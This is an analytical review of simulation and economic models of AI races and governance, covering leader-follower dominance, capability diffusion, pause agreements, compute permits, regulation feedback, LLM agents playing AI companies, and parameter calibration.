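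Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel drove two, because hardware shortages usually limit the growth of deployment. These are shares of parameter draws, not probabilities, and the range chosen for *a* means that five-eighths of the draws include an intelligence explosion. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

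### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma then reran the 2,024 extreme cases with the follower acting once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and their supply chains. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and adds 0.04 to a and 0.02 to c. "Ecosystem containment" represents measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other markets. At medium strength, it cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent and adds 0.02 to b. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

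| Share of runs in which the policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial: weak / medium / strong | 3.0% / 6.2% / 11.5% | 30.1% / 67.5% / 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment: weak / medium / strong | 0.3% / 0.6% / 0.8% | 9.6% / 14.5% / 19.3% |

The columns differ partly because of the size of the changes. Strong denial adds only 0.06 to a, which can be as low as −0.50 in an intelligence explosion, so a stays negative in most of those runs. A larger change would do better, but the model provides no basis for estimating how much real export controls could change a. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

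The results only partly support Sytsma's conclusion that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if it starts early, roughly twice as often as when it starts at the fivefold trigger. Without one, strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points, and at the fivefold trigger it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. The model also assumes that the policies have no economic cost for the follower, and a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income might struggle to cut off that rival's chips.

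### Limits of the RAND model

The model's linear equations are the most important limit on interpreting the hundredfold gap, because they keep each loop at the same strength however large the gap becomes. Gaps are measured as logarithms, so if a gap doubles in a year, a hundredfold lead becomes a ten-thousandfold one. Leads this large grow from fiftyfold to a hundredfold quickly, which helps explain why lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 adds only about one percentage point to the share of extreme runs. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would take off, and those that did would level off at a very large size.

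Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every job, though an appendix shows that relaxing this doesn't rule out dominance. The model has no alliances, no explicit trade between the blocs, and no alignment failures, misuse or loss of control. It therefore can't show whether racing makes a catastrophe more likely, which is the main question in the race games. Its projections are conditional on AI working as its operators intend.

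Some of the ranges come from data on earlier technologies, but Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent. The problem extends beyond RAND. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers still lack models that use validated parameters to link AI's technical abilities to changes in society. Even predicting how much a model's coding ability will help software developers is difficult, according to the review.

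### How capabilities spread

There is more evidence about the spread of AI capabilities, which determines a. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), an influential early analysis, starts from the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. This cost falls because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. For AI chips, computation per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

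Together, those two trends would cut costs about 160-fold over four years. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017, so the trends predict a cost of about $6 in 2021. The actual cost was $5. The match is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test because the algorithm trend comes from the same image task.

Falling costs let more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and give each developer more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Capabilities therefore spread, but the biggest spenders also improve and can keep reaching new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap, while a ceiling on useful performance would let others catch up. Their model is conceptual, and its curves illustrate the argument rather than show measured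 data.

More recent work disagrees about how fast capabilities spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download, have often matched expensive proprietary models in less than a year. If that gap shrinks, regulators may need many more developers to comply, or may have to enforce rules through hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more training compute, and that better algorithms matter most for smaller, cheaper models. Developers keep a meaningful part of those algorithmic gains to themselves, so capabilities may spread more slowly than people often assume.

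### A simulation of catching up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts diffusion into a simulation. It extends the model of racing laboratories to two countries, one of them six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, and also closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap G shrinks at the rate r + δG, where r is the speed of the follower's own research. With r constant, the follower catches up after

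T = ln(1 + δG/r) / δ

months. This is longer than the original lead because there is less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's calibration a six-month lead lasts 12 months, δ is 10.6 percent a month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

Gan calculated the 81 percent figure from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The project's range for the lead is four to eight months. Under the simpler formula, a four-month lead implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

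This uncertainty matters for policy. Gan calculates that halving diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, would add 1.3 months. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because halving that growth leaves the follower's current speed unchanged. In the simpler formula, a 10 percent cut in diffusion and a 10 percent cut in the follower's own research each add about 0.6 months when the lead is six months. Cutting diffusion does more if the lead is four months and cutting research does more if it is eight, so the ranking of the two policies reverses within the project's own range.

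Gan's main result is that monitoring an agreement between the two countries to pause eventually costs more than they gain from cooperating. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep getting more chips, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors then have less time to detect the cheating, so monitoring has to become more intensive.

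With Gan's chosen values, the agreement remains workable until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These values include lower risks of catastrophe than Gan's simulation does. With the simulated risks, the agreement is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It is unworkable before month 6.1 because a new race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating. The equations imply that catch-up time falls during a pause whenever compute keeps growing, but the dates depend on payoffs, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of those.

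The two models also differ greatly on how fast technology spreads. At Gan's rate, diffusion alone halves a gap in about six and a half months, while the fastest rate in Sytsma's range takes 2.3 years. If β and ρ are both 0.5 and b is 0.225, the middle of each range, a lead grows at Sytsma's fastest rate when hardware is plentiful, because 0.25 is greater than ab, which is 0.07. With the same values, Gan's rate of about 1.28 a year makes ab 0.29, so the lead shrinks. The rates do not measure quite the same thing, since Gan's is for AI capability and Sytsma's is for an economy's technology as a whole. Still, a better estimate of the diffusion rate could reverse the main conclusion. Observing how long open-weight developers lag behind is not enough to estimate it, because a steady lag is compatible with many combinations of copying and independent research.

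### Compute thresholds and permits

Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold, which regulators use to decide which models need extra scrutiny, are easier to test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. Its median forecast for 10²⁶ operations is 81 models. Epoch AI, a research group, extrapolates current trends to about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Constant percentage growth between those dates would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, reasonably close to Kumar and Manning's median. The 2027 figure can soon be checked against a count of published models. A correct forecast would support the projected growth in large training runs, but it would not test any feedback loop.

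Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests capping the total compute for high-stakes training runs and letting developers trade permits. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Christoph expects trading to minimize the cost of compliance, and proposes random audits with rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. The article does not simulate the market. Researchers could use an agent-based model to explore when developers would split training runs to stay below the threshold, one of the difficulties Christoph lists.

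*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping only the compute that serves consumers, partly out of concern that limiting training would harm research. Because serving customers and doing research require the same chips, a company that had to serve fewer customers might use the spare chips to train stronger models, a side effect that a feedback model could reveal. But the company might also earn less and buy fewer chips, so the overall effect would depend on which response was stronger.

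### A model of public pressure and regulation

In all these models, the modeller imposes regulation from outside by changing a parameter. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system-dynamics model in which regulation is part of the feedback. The team wanted to study how governments might limit or pause the development of more capable AI.

The model has four main sets of feedback loops. AI capabilities reinforce themselves, because better AI provides better research tools and attracts investment. Safety research also benefits from better AI, but has to control more powerful systems. As capabilities grow, present harms and fears of future ones increase public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows this growth. Activists speed up this response, while companies with money at stake lobby to obstruct it.

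The team began with plain-English stories about cause and effect. Some members looked for research that supported or contradicted the stories, while others drew maps of the connections, which the team then turned into equations. Nearly every variable runs on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full AGI, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The scales make it easy to connect very different variables, but they have no natural units, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that public grievance is 0.4 rather than 0.6. The model also replaces sudden accidents with a smooth incident rate, although a single shocking accident might change public opinion more than many small ones.

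A smaller model by the same team isolates one question, which is when a limiter such as regulation can stop a process that feeds itself. The result depends on two rates. One is how fast capacity accelerates, and the other is how fast the gap between capacity and the limiter turns into more limitation. Two equations reproduce the behaviour that the team describes:

dC/dt = g(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

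C is capacity, L is the limiter, g is the acceleration rate and k is the response rate. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap C − L changes at (g − k) times its own size. If k is less than g, the gap and capacity both grow exponentially. If k equals g, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If k is greater than g, the gap closes and capacity levels off. Everything else reportedly affects only the timing and the final level.

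The team concludes from the larger model that political responses get weaker and are delayed at every step between an accident and a new law. Anything that removes a step could be valuable, so a modest transparency law might matter more than it seems. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from the model structure the team chose, not from data on how governments have responded to accidents.

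### The case for a model without forecasts

Critics of system dynamics object that putting precise numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. The AI Safety Camp team replies that building the model had the opposite effect. Members became uncomfortable with assumptions that had seemed harmless once they had to make them exact enough to calculate with, and their list of known unknowns grew. They consider the map of causes their main product and use the model's output mostly as a consistency check. If the output looks implausible, they reconsider the logic behind it.

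The reply is convincing about the people who build a model, but less so about those who only use it. The team designed the adjustable settings for activists and policymakers, who can move a slider and see a curve without having argued about the equation behind it. The consistency check is also limited, because if the builders revise the model whenever its results conflict with their intuition, agreement between the two is no evidence that either is right.

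The team did not vary the parameters over reasonable ranges to see which results hold (a sensitivity analysis), citing a lack of time and limited software. It calls this analysis the natural next step and says that results that depend on very precise settings would be a sign of error in the model.

Even the small model shows why the analysis is needed. If g is 0.5 a year and k is 1, regulation responds twice as fast as capacity accelerates, so the gap should close. But laws take time to pass, so regulators may be reacting to the gap as it was some time ago. If that delay is longer than about 1.2 years, the model produces ever larger swings between too little regulation and too much.

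## Simulations in which language models play the companies

In the models described so far, companies and governments follow equations or short rules that the modeller wrote. In a generative agent-based model, language models make some or all of the actors' decisions. The modeller describes a company's situation in ordinary English, and a language model replies with a decision and the reasons for it. A simulated company can then react to things that are hard to put into an equation, such as a news story about a rival. But nobody can read the decision rule, because it is encoded in a network's billions of parameters.

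### Four language models play their own developers

In a small proof of concept from 2026, Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek. Each company has some compute, capital and influence, and so do the two countries in the game, the United States and China. Companies and countries also have scores from 0 to 100 on four values, which include transparency and tolerance of risk. A game lasts three turns, and each turn represents a year:

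1. Each country's compute grows, and a scheduled event may occur, such as new tariffs on AI hardware.
2. Each language model writes out its reasoning and proposes up to two actions, without seeing the other companies' proposals.
3. A panel of three language models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) checks that the proposals obey the rules and fit each company's profile. A company can revise its proposal twice before it loses its turn.
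4. The program carries out the actions and rations compute if companies ask for more than their country can supply.
5. Another panel of the same three models scores the prosperity of the whole world and how well each company behaved that year.
6. A further panel adjusts each country's values by up to five points, and the program works out the companies' overall scores.

The builders ran dozens of games. Companies became more open after a scheduled breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work inside, and hoarded resources after governments took partial control of the industry. Games in which the companies sent each other messages ended with higher prosperity scores. But the companies chose whether to send messages, so those already inclined to cooperate may have sent more of them. The builders call these observations preliminary and say three turns are too few to show whether cooperation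 would last.

A more basic problem is that the players cannot choose safety over speed. They can buy compute, speed up infrastructure, invest, build influence, publish a narrative, weaken a competitor or lobby a government, but they cannot do safety research or sign an agreement. Safety enters only through the judges' scores for behaviour. Honest messages and restraint in buying compute paid off when the builders gave those scores more weight, but collecting resources worked better when they gave them less. Whether the companies race therefore depends heavily on a weight that the builders chose. Three of the four players, all but DeepSeek's model, are also scored by a judge from their own model family. Claude improved its score the most, but this design cannot separate good play from the judges' preferences.

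### Language models plan and rules run the market

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) give language models a narrower role in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. They study benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI companies publish scores, and ask whether having the evaluator keep the questions and scoring private makes the scores a better guide to what customers get.

The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 consumer segments. Language models plan for the companies, the funders and the regulator. Fixed rules govern the consumers, the media and the effects of decisions, such as how fast a company's AI improves. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

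Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe each company's AI: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to carry out tasks with tools. A benchmark score is a weighted average of the six, plus random noise. Consumers' satisfaction is also a weighted average, but with weights that reflect their needs. For example, a hospital puts 0.48 of its weight on safety, while a marketing department puts 0.55 on communication. The gap for a benchmark is its published score minus the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble what it tests, so a positive gap means the score overstates how well the AI meets those needs.

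Every month, each company's language model receives the company's latest scores, market share and funding, its recent accidents, rivals' announcements, news headlines and the model's own notes from the previous two months. It then chooses, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more", how to change spending on research, safety and product development, and how much attention to give each benchmark. The program turns these choices into new capabilities. The evaluator then publishes scores, accidents happen at random, the media report on the month, consumers switch companies, and the regulator and funders respond.

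Safety spending helps a company by making accidents less likely. The program starts from a 20 percent monthly chance of an accident at each company and multiplies it by 1 minus 1.5 times the share of the budget that goes to safety. If nothing else changes, raising that share from 10 to 40 percent cuts the chance by about half. In one run, a critical accident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. When Dave and colleagues removed accidents, the company that usually leads ended with 78 to 82 percent of the market, compared with 59 to 74 percent in matching runs with accidents.

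The program limits both what the language models can decide and what they are told. When it directs research, it always gives 80 percent of the weight to what the company thinks benchmarks reward and 20 percent to what the company thinks consumers need. A language model can favour one benchmark over another, but it can't decide to stop pursuing higher benchmark scores. The monthly message also leaves out the regulator's actions, so a company learns about a sanction only from its effects. The simulation therefore can't show whether a language model would improve safety after reading about a penalty, which is one of the main things a regulator would want to know.

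### What happened when the benchmarks became private

The case study compares a market in which all 13 benchmarks are public with one in which all are private. Private benchmarks report scores every three months and use scoring weights that differ somewhat from the published ones. When language models did the planning, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 benchmarks and widened on three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

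The clinical benchmark shows how privacy can backfire. It mainly tests knowledge, with a weight of 0.65, and gives reasoning 0.20. But the 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more than knowledge, so companies end up better at reasoning. The private version moves some credit from knowledge to reasoning. Suppose a company has 0.7 for reasoning and 0.6 for knowledge, and the private version moves 0.1 of the weight. The company's score rises by 0.01 although hospitals get exactly the same product. In general,

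change in gap = c · (w_private − w_public)

where c is the list of six capabilities and each w is a list of six scoring weights. If the benchmark already promised too much, a rise in the score widens the gap. If it promised too little, the same rise shrinks it.

In one test of this result, Dave and colleagues replaced the language models with simple rules. They ran this version 50 times for each condition, compared with 10 runs using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The change went in the same direction in both versions for 12 of the 13 benchmarks and was close to zero in both for the other. The rule-based companies cannot read which benchmarks are private, so the result does not come from a language model's reaction to the word "private". But both versions use the same formulas for scores and satisfaction, so their agreement is not evidence that those formulas are right.

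Another test kept the benchmarks private but used their public scoring weights. Each gap then widened in 40 to 70 percent of runs, roughly what chance would produce, whereas the gaps on the three problem benchmarks had widened in every language-model run. This is good evidence that the change in weights, not the reporting delay, causes the pattern inside the simulation.

A simple statistical model predicts each company's final capabilities from its starting capabilities and budget. Putting these predictions into the formula above accounts for 97.4 percent of the variance in the gap changes, and using the capabilities that the full simulation produced raises this only to 97.6 percent. This small difference doesn't show that 40 months of planning by language models add nothing, because most of the variance lies between benchmarks and comes from differences in scoring weights that the researchers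 wrote by hand and used in both calculations. The simulated months do matter for the direction of the gap changes, because applying the formula to the companies' starting capabilities gets it wrong on three benchmarks.

A better way to find what drives the result is to score the same final capabilities with both sets of weights. In the rule-based runs, the difference in weights accounts for 93 to 96 percent of the change, and the companies developed in almost the same way whether the benchmarks were public or private. Dave and colleagues did not repeat the calculation for the language-model runs, where companies might respond more. So far, the main finding mostly shows how benchmarks add up scores and provides very little evidence of how AI companies react to them.

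### Where the choice of language model matters

The researchers also ran each condition three times with Claude Opus 4.6 and three times with GPT-5.5. The benchmarks with the largest gaps followed the same pattern, which is reassuring but expected if the scoring weights largely determine the gaps. Other results changed with the model, so conclusions about safety spending would depend on which model played the companies. Companies played by Opus spent 20 to 24 percent of their budgets on safety on average, compared with 26 to 30 percent for Sonnet and 26 to 32 percent for GPT-5.5. Sonnet mentioned accidents in about 62 percent of its written plans, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 21 percent.

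A test modelled on DeepSeek's January 2025 release gave even less stable results. In month 25, the program raised the open-weight company's reasoning, knowledge and coding to 95 percent of the leader's level. It also added news to every language model's prompt that the company claimed to match the leaders at about a tenth of the training cost. The models soon repeated this news in their written reasoning. In the original run, four of the five other companies raised the share of their budgets going to research, by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three re-runs, the changes ranged from a cut of 8 points to a rise of 4, and their direction differed between companies and between runs. The test shows that news placed in the prompt reaches the models' reasoning, which is a minimal requirement. It does not show how a real company would respond to a cheap rival, and Dave and colleagues draw no conclusion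 about spending from it.

The researchers offer hypotheses rather than predictions because the outcomes can't be observed. Outsiders can't see companies' true capabilities or research budgets, and nobody has made every benchmark in a set private while keeping the set otherwise unchanged. The researchers therefore require the model to get only the direction and order of effects right, and they grade each assumption by how much evidence supports it. Even the directions are conditional. In rule-based runs where the opening benchmarks included a test of specialist expertise, the clinical and legal gaps never widened. Four of the 13 results reverse when the researchers count only the consumers who care most about safety.

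The hypothesis that a private benchmark may reward different abilities from its public version is still useful. Researchers could test it without simulating any companies, by checking whether models strong at reasoning gain on the private part of a real medical benchmark.

### Can a language model follow the race game?

It makes sense to check whether a language model understands a game before interpreting its choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports such a check for the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han tested on people. The check consisted of 41 questions about the rules, the current state of a race and the payoffs, put in several forms to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

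| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state from the history | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model recalled the rules correctly but often failed to track the state of the race, so it would have passed a test of recall alone. These scores are probably weak evidence about much larger models, and the researchers did not ask the better-known models in their study the same questions. The useful lesson is about method, since valid-looking moves in every round do not prove that a model is tracking the state of the race.

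The researchers then kept the rules the same but gave players a card with the immediate consequences of each choice already worked out. Unsafe choices rose from 52.0 to 60.8 percent. Only 3.3 percent of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up as the races went on. The uncertainty ranges for the two percentages overlap, so this is modest evidence.

Another test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and placed the game in different stories. The story changed the rate of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but had no effect when Q meant safe. The researchers warn against relying on this result because they did not fully balance the two letter assignments and the model failed the accompanying comprehension test.

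### Less variety than people

Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also played the two-player race against copies of themselves, and the researchers compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

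This table shows why a simulation in which each language model plays its own developer could mislead. With these models, Google would look far more reckless than Anthropic. But the two GPT models, which have the same developer, differ by 37 percentage points. The differences seem to be specific to individual models, and there is no reason to think they match differences between the companies.

A model can also come close to the human average while behaving very differently from people. *Humans Are More Diverse* sorts the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns. Every Claude Opus 5 race that the researchers analysed fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The best predictor of behaviour was the opponent's last move for both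 people and Claude Sonnet 5, the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the stated risk of a setback for two of the Gemini models.

Some of this contrast comes from the design, because the human sample contains hundreds of different people, while each model's sample is one system answering the same instructions repeatedly. Giving the model a different personality in each race might make the comparison fairer. Modellers often do this, but it can change more than they intend. In races with three to five players and no assigned personality, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the two most risk-tolerant personalities, it made unsafe choices 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. A race simulation should help to show whether falling behind makes a company less careful,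 but here the result depended on the sentence in the prompt that assigned the personality.

### How much evidence a simulated result needs

Changes that look even more trivial can have larger effects. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's instructions described a strategic person who wants the highest payoff, in a paragraph in one version and in a bulleted list with the same meaning in another. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

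| Model | Difference in cooperation between persona formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 percentage points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 percentage points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 percentage point |

GPT-5.2 cooperated far more when it read the paragraph than when it read the bullet points. A researcher who used only bullet points would have concluded that strategic players rarely cooperate, and one who tested both formats only on DeepSeek would have concluded that formatting doesn't matter. Changing how the players saw the history of the game, however, made little difference. It is hard to guess in advance which details will matter. Ordinary agent-based models don't have this problem, because a rule gives the same result however the modeller lays it out.

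Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of testing should match the strength of the claim. Researchers who use a simulation to suggest a possible effect should at least show that the effect does not depend on one prompt, one run or one model. A claim about why something happens needs tests of the agents' descriptions, memory and interactions, and of how the researcher measures the outcome. Policy advice needs the most testing, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a forecast.

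They also distinguish changes that shouldn't affect the result from changes that might. If rewriting a company's profile as a list changes the result, the finding is an artefact. Adding a company to the market may well change the result, and that difference helps to show where the finding applies.

Ye and colleagues accept the objection that all research methods are sensitive to such choices, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this, while simulations with language models have few. Cost is a less convincing objection than it used to be. Dave and colleagues say they stopped at ten runs per condition because a 40-month run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs one to two dollars. At that price, matching the 50 rule-based runs in all five of their conditions would have cost a few hundred dollars.

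By this standard, the private-benchmark result is fairly well supported as a hypothesis. It appeared with three language models and also with rules that involve no prompt, so prompt wording cannot explain it. To meet the same standard, the game in which four models play their developers would need many more runs, with reworded prompts and with the models swapped between companies.

### Stable results can still be wrong

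A simulation could pass every robustness test and still misrepresent the world. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 generative agent-based models on subjects from social media to epidemics and war. For 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers asked a language model to judge how realistic another language model was. Most of the studies relied on a single run, and none did the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary.

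The reviewers found that even researchers who compared a simulation with real data often compared the wrong thing. Several teams built simulated social networks to study the effects of a platform's algorithms, then checked whether the agents' posts read like real ones. For that purpose, they needed to check how and when the agents reacted to each other. The same mistake is possible with simulated AI companies, because a language model can write a realistic budget memo and still choose a budget that no executive would.

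Language models have also been trained on accounts of the events they are supposed to simulate. A model that plays a country in a historical war may reproduce the alliances that actually formed instead of working out what that country would do. Dave and colleagues gave their companies invented names so that the models could not draw on the reputations of real ones, but the profiles may partly defeat this purpose. One describes a laboratory that builds frontier AI because safety problems emerge at scale and hopes to start a race to the top. A model trained on text about the industry could easily recognise this laboratory as Anthropic.

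Larooij and Törnberg argue that agent-based models have earned trust either by matching detailed data closely or by being so simple, like Schelling's model of segregation, that anyone can see how the result comes about. They doubt that language models suit either approach, because their behaviour is hard to calibrate and explain. They see some promise in using language models to study things that simple rules handle badly, such as the influence of the stories people tell about their own society. AI races may be an example, because companies and governments talk constantly about who is ahead.

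### The builders' reply

Dave and colleagues cite this critique and designed their simulation in response to it. They use language models only to make strategic plans, run the market on rules that anyone can inspect, and make claims about patterns instead of exact values. They also point out that their agents represent institutions. A strategy team works from written reports of incidents, rivals' moves and regulatory news, so a system that reads text is a more natural stand-in for it than for a person scrolling through social media. A game with this many actors is also too complicated to solve analytically.

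The rule-based version is the best part of this reply because it lets the researchers remove the language models and see what changes. The rules would have been enough wherever the two versions agree, as they do on private benchmarks, and they cost about a thousandth as much to run. But nothing inside the simulation shows which version is right when they disagree, as they did when the researchers let the evaluator sell extra benchmark attempts to the companies. The market became more concentrated in the rule-based runs and less concentrated in the two language-model runs, although there were too few runs to establish either effect firmly.

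Language models can still be useful for suggesting behaviour that the rules leave out. When private benchmarks showed no change for a month, the simulated companies repeatedly reasoned that the scores were late and that they should keep to their plans. No rule told them to do this, and a researcher could ask real companies whether they reason the same way. Treating the language models' decisions as evidence would require comparing them with decisions that real companies have made. Dave and colleagues note that testing their imitation of the DeepSeek release would require data on how real companies changed their research spending in early 2025. Even with that data, the test might be compromised if the model was trained after the release, because its training data might include what the companies did.

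The problem is much smaller when language models take part as products, because they then represent only themselves. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which seven real models answer factual questions for ten simulated users, who gradually favour the models that answer them correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven, won 58 percent of the traffic in the second half of a run when it had been available from the start, but only 36 percent when it arrived halfway through. The researchers can check each of the models' answers, but they wrote the rule that determines the users' loyalty, so the size of the early advantage needs testing against the habits of real customers.

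## Where the parameter values come from

Every model described so far contains numbers that somebody had to choose, such as the speed advantage of unsafe work or the monthly chance of an accident. Modellers often say they calibrated these numbers, but they use the word for two different practices.

Modellers either set an input from outside evidence or adjust it until the model's output agrees with data. For example, data centre operators have records of how quickly chips wear out, so a modeller can use those records to set the wear rate for company A's chips. Nobody records how strongly company B reacts when company A releases a product, so a modeller might try different strengths and keep the one that produces realistic release dates.

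A match between simulated and real release dates is stronger evidence for a model if the modeller chose its parameter values without using the real dates, because the simulated dates could then have been badly wrong. If the modeller used the real dates to choose the values, a match is partly guaranteed.

### Fitting a model to its outputs

Suppose that 40 percent of B's releases come within a month of one of A's, and that B releases something every three months on average. A model of the two companies has one unknown, the strength of B's reaction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method of simulated moments finds a value in four steps:

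1. Choose a few summary facts about the data, called moments. Here they are the 40 percent and the three months.
2. Pick a trial strength, run the model several hundred times and average the same two facts across the runs.
3. Square the difference between each simulated fact and the real one, give more weight to the facts that the data measure precisely, and add up the results.
4. Change the strength and repeat until the total is as small as possible.

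A model with one adjustable number can fail to match two facts. If a strength of 0.4 gives the right 40 percent but makes B release something every six weeks, and no other strength does better, something is wrong with the model's structure. When there are as many adjustable numbers as facts, a good fit is much easier to get and is much weaker evidence for the model. Weakening imitation in the race game until it matched three rates of unsafe choices was an informal version of this kind of fitting. It used two adjustable numbers, as well as a strategy added after seeing how people played.

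Approximate Bayesian computation produces a range of values. The modeller draws perhaps 10,000 strengths at random from a starting range, runs the model once with each, and keeps only the strengths whose runs came close to the real facts, say within two percentage points and a week. If most of the strengths kept lie between 0.3 and 0.5, that is the plausible range. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the data contain no information about B's reaction, and a single best-fitting value could easily hide this. The main drawback is the number of runs. A 40-month run of the benchmark simulation with language models costs one to two dollars, so 10,000 runs would cost $10,000 to $20,000.

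Both methods need a target to match. Release dates and prices are on record, but AI catastrophes are not, so a modeller can only fit the risk of catastrophe to somebody's opinion of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does this to estimate how much a month of safety research reduces later risk. The AI Futures Project put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a stricter regime. Gan treats the 40 percent as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start and looks for the productivity of safety research that would produce it.

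A reader can nearly reproduce the answer by hand. In the model, a probability P corresponds to a total danger of −ln(1 − P), which is 1.39 for 75 percent and 0.51 for 40 percent. Ignoring the small risk during the pause itself, twelve months of safety research must reduce the danger by a factor of 2.7, so each month contributes ln(2.7)/12, or about 0.083. Gan's full calculation gives 0.086. If the forecasters had said 50 percent instead of 40, the same equation would give 0.060, 30 percent lower. The arithmetic is the same as in fitting to data, but the target is the forecasters' judgment. Gan notes that matching that judgment does not validate the assumed danger or the assumed returns to safety research.

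### One calibrated number

Dave and colleagues grade the assumptions behind their result about private benchmarks, which makes their simulation unusually easy to assess. They call an assumption calibrated if they fitted it to external data, anchored if literature or data broadly support it, and stipulated if they chose it for a reason but have no direct evidence. Of the twelve assumptions they list, one is calibrated, two are anchored, six are stipulated, and three are partly anchored and partly stipulated.

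The calibrated parameter is the delay before a private benchmark publishes its scores. Dave and colleagues started with Epoch AI's archive of results for eight leading companies on 24 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks whose scores change much more often than companies release major models. For three others, where the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, they ignored all results after the last improvement in the best score.

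For each company and benchmark, they then listed the dates on which the company beat its own best score and averaged the gaps. A company that beat its best score in January, March and August would have gaps of two and five months, for an average of 3.5. They sorted the 20 remaining benchmarks into seven areas, such as coding and mathematics. For each area, they took the median for each company and then the median across companies. They set the delay to three months because the seven results lie between 2.47 and 3.28 months. Using only the five companies that have held the overall lead since 2023 hardly changes the results.

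This is careful work, but it measures how often companies improve, while the simulation requires a value for how long an evaluator waits before publishing. The two could easily differ. The delay is the best-supported number in the simulation, but it hardly matters to the main finding. When the researchers kept the delay and removed only the difference between public and private scoring weights, the pattern disappeared.

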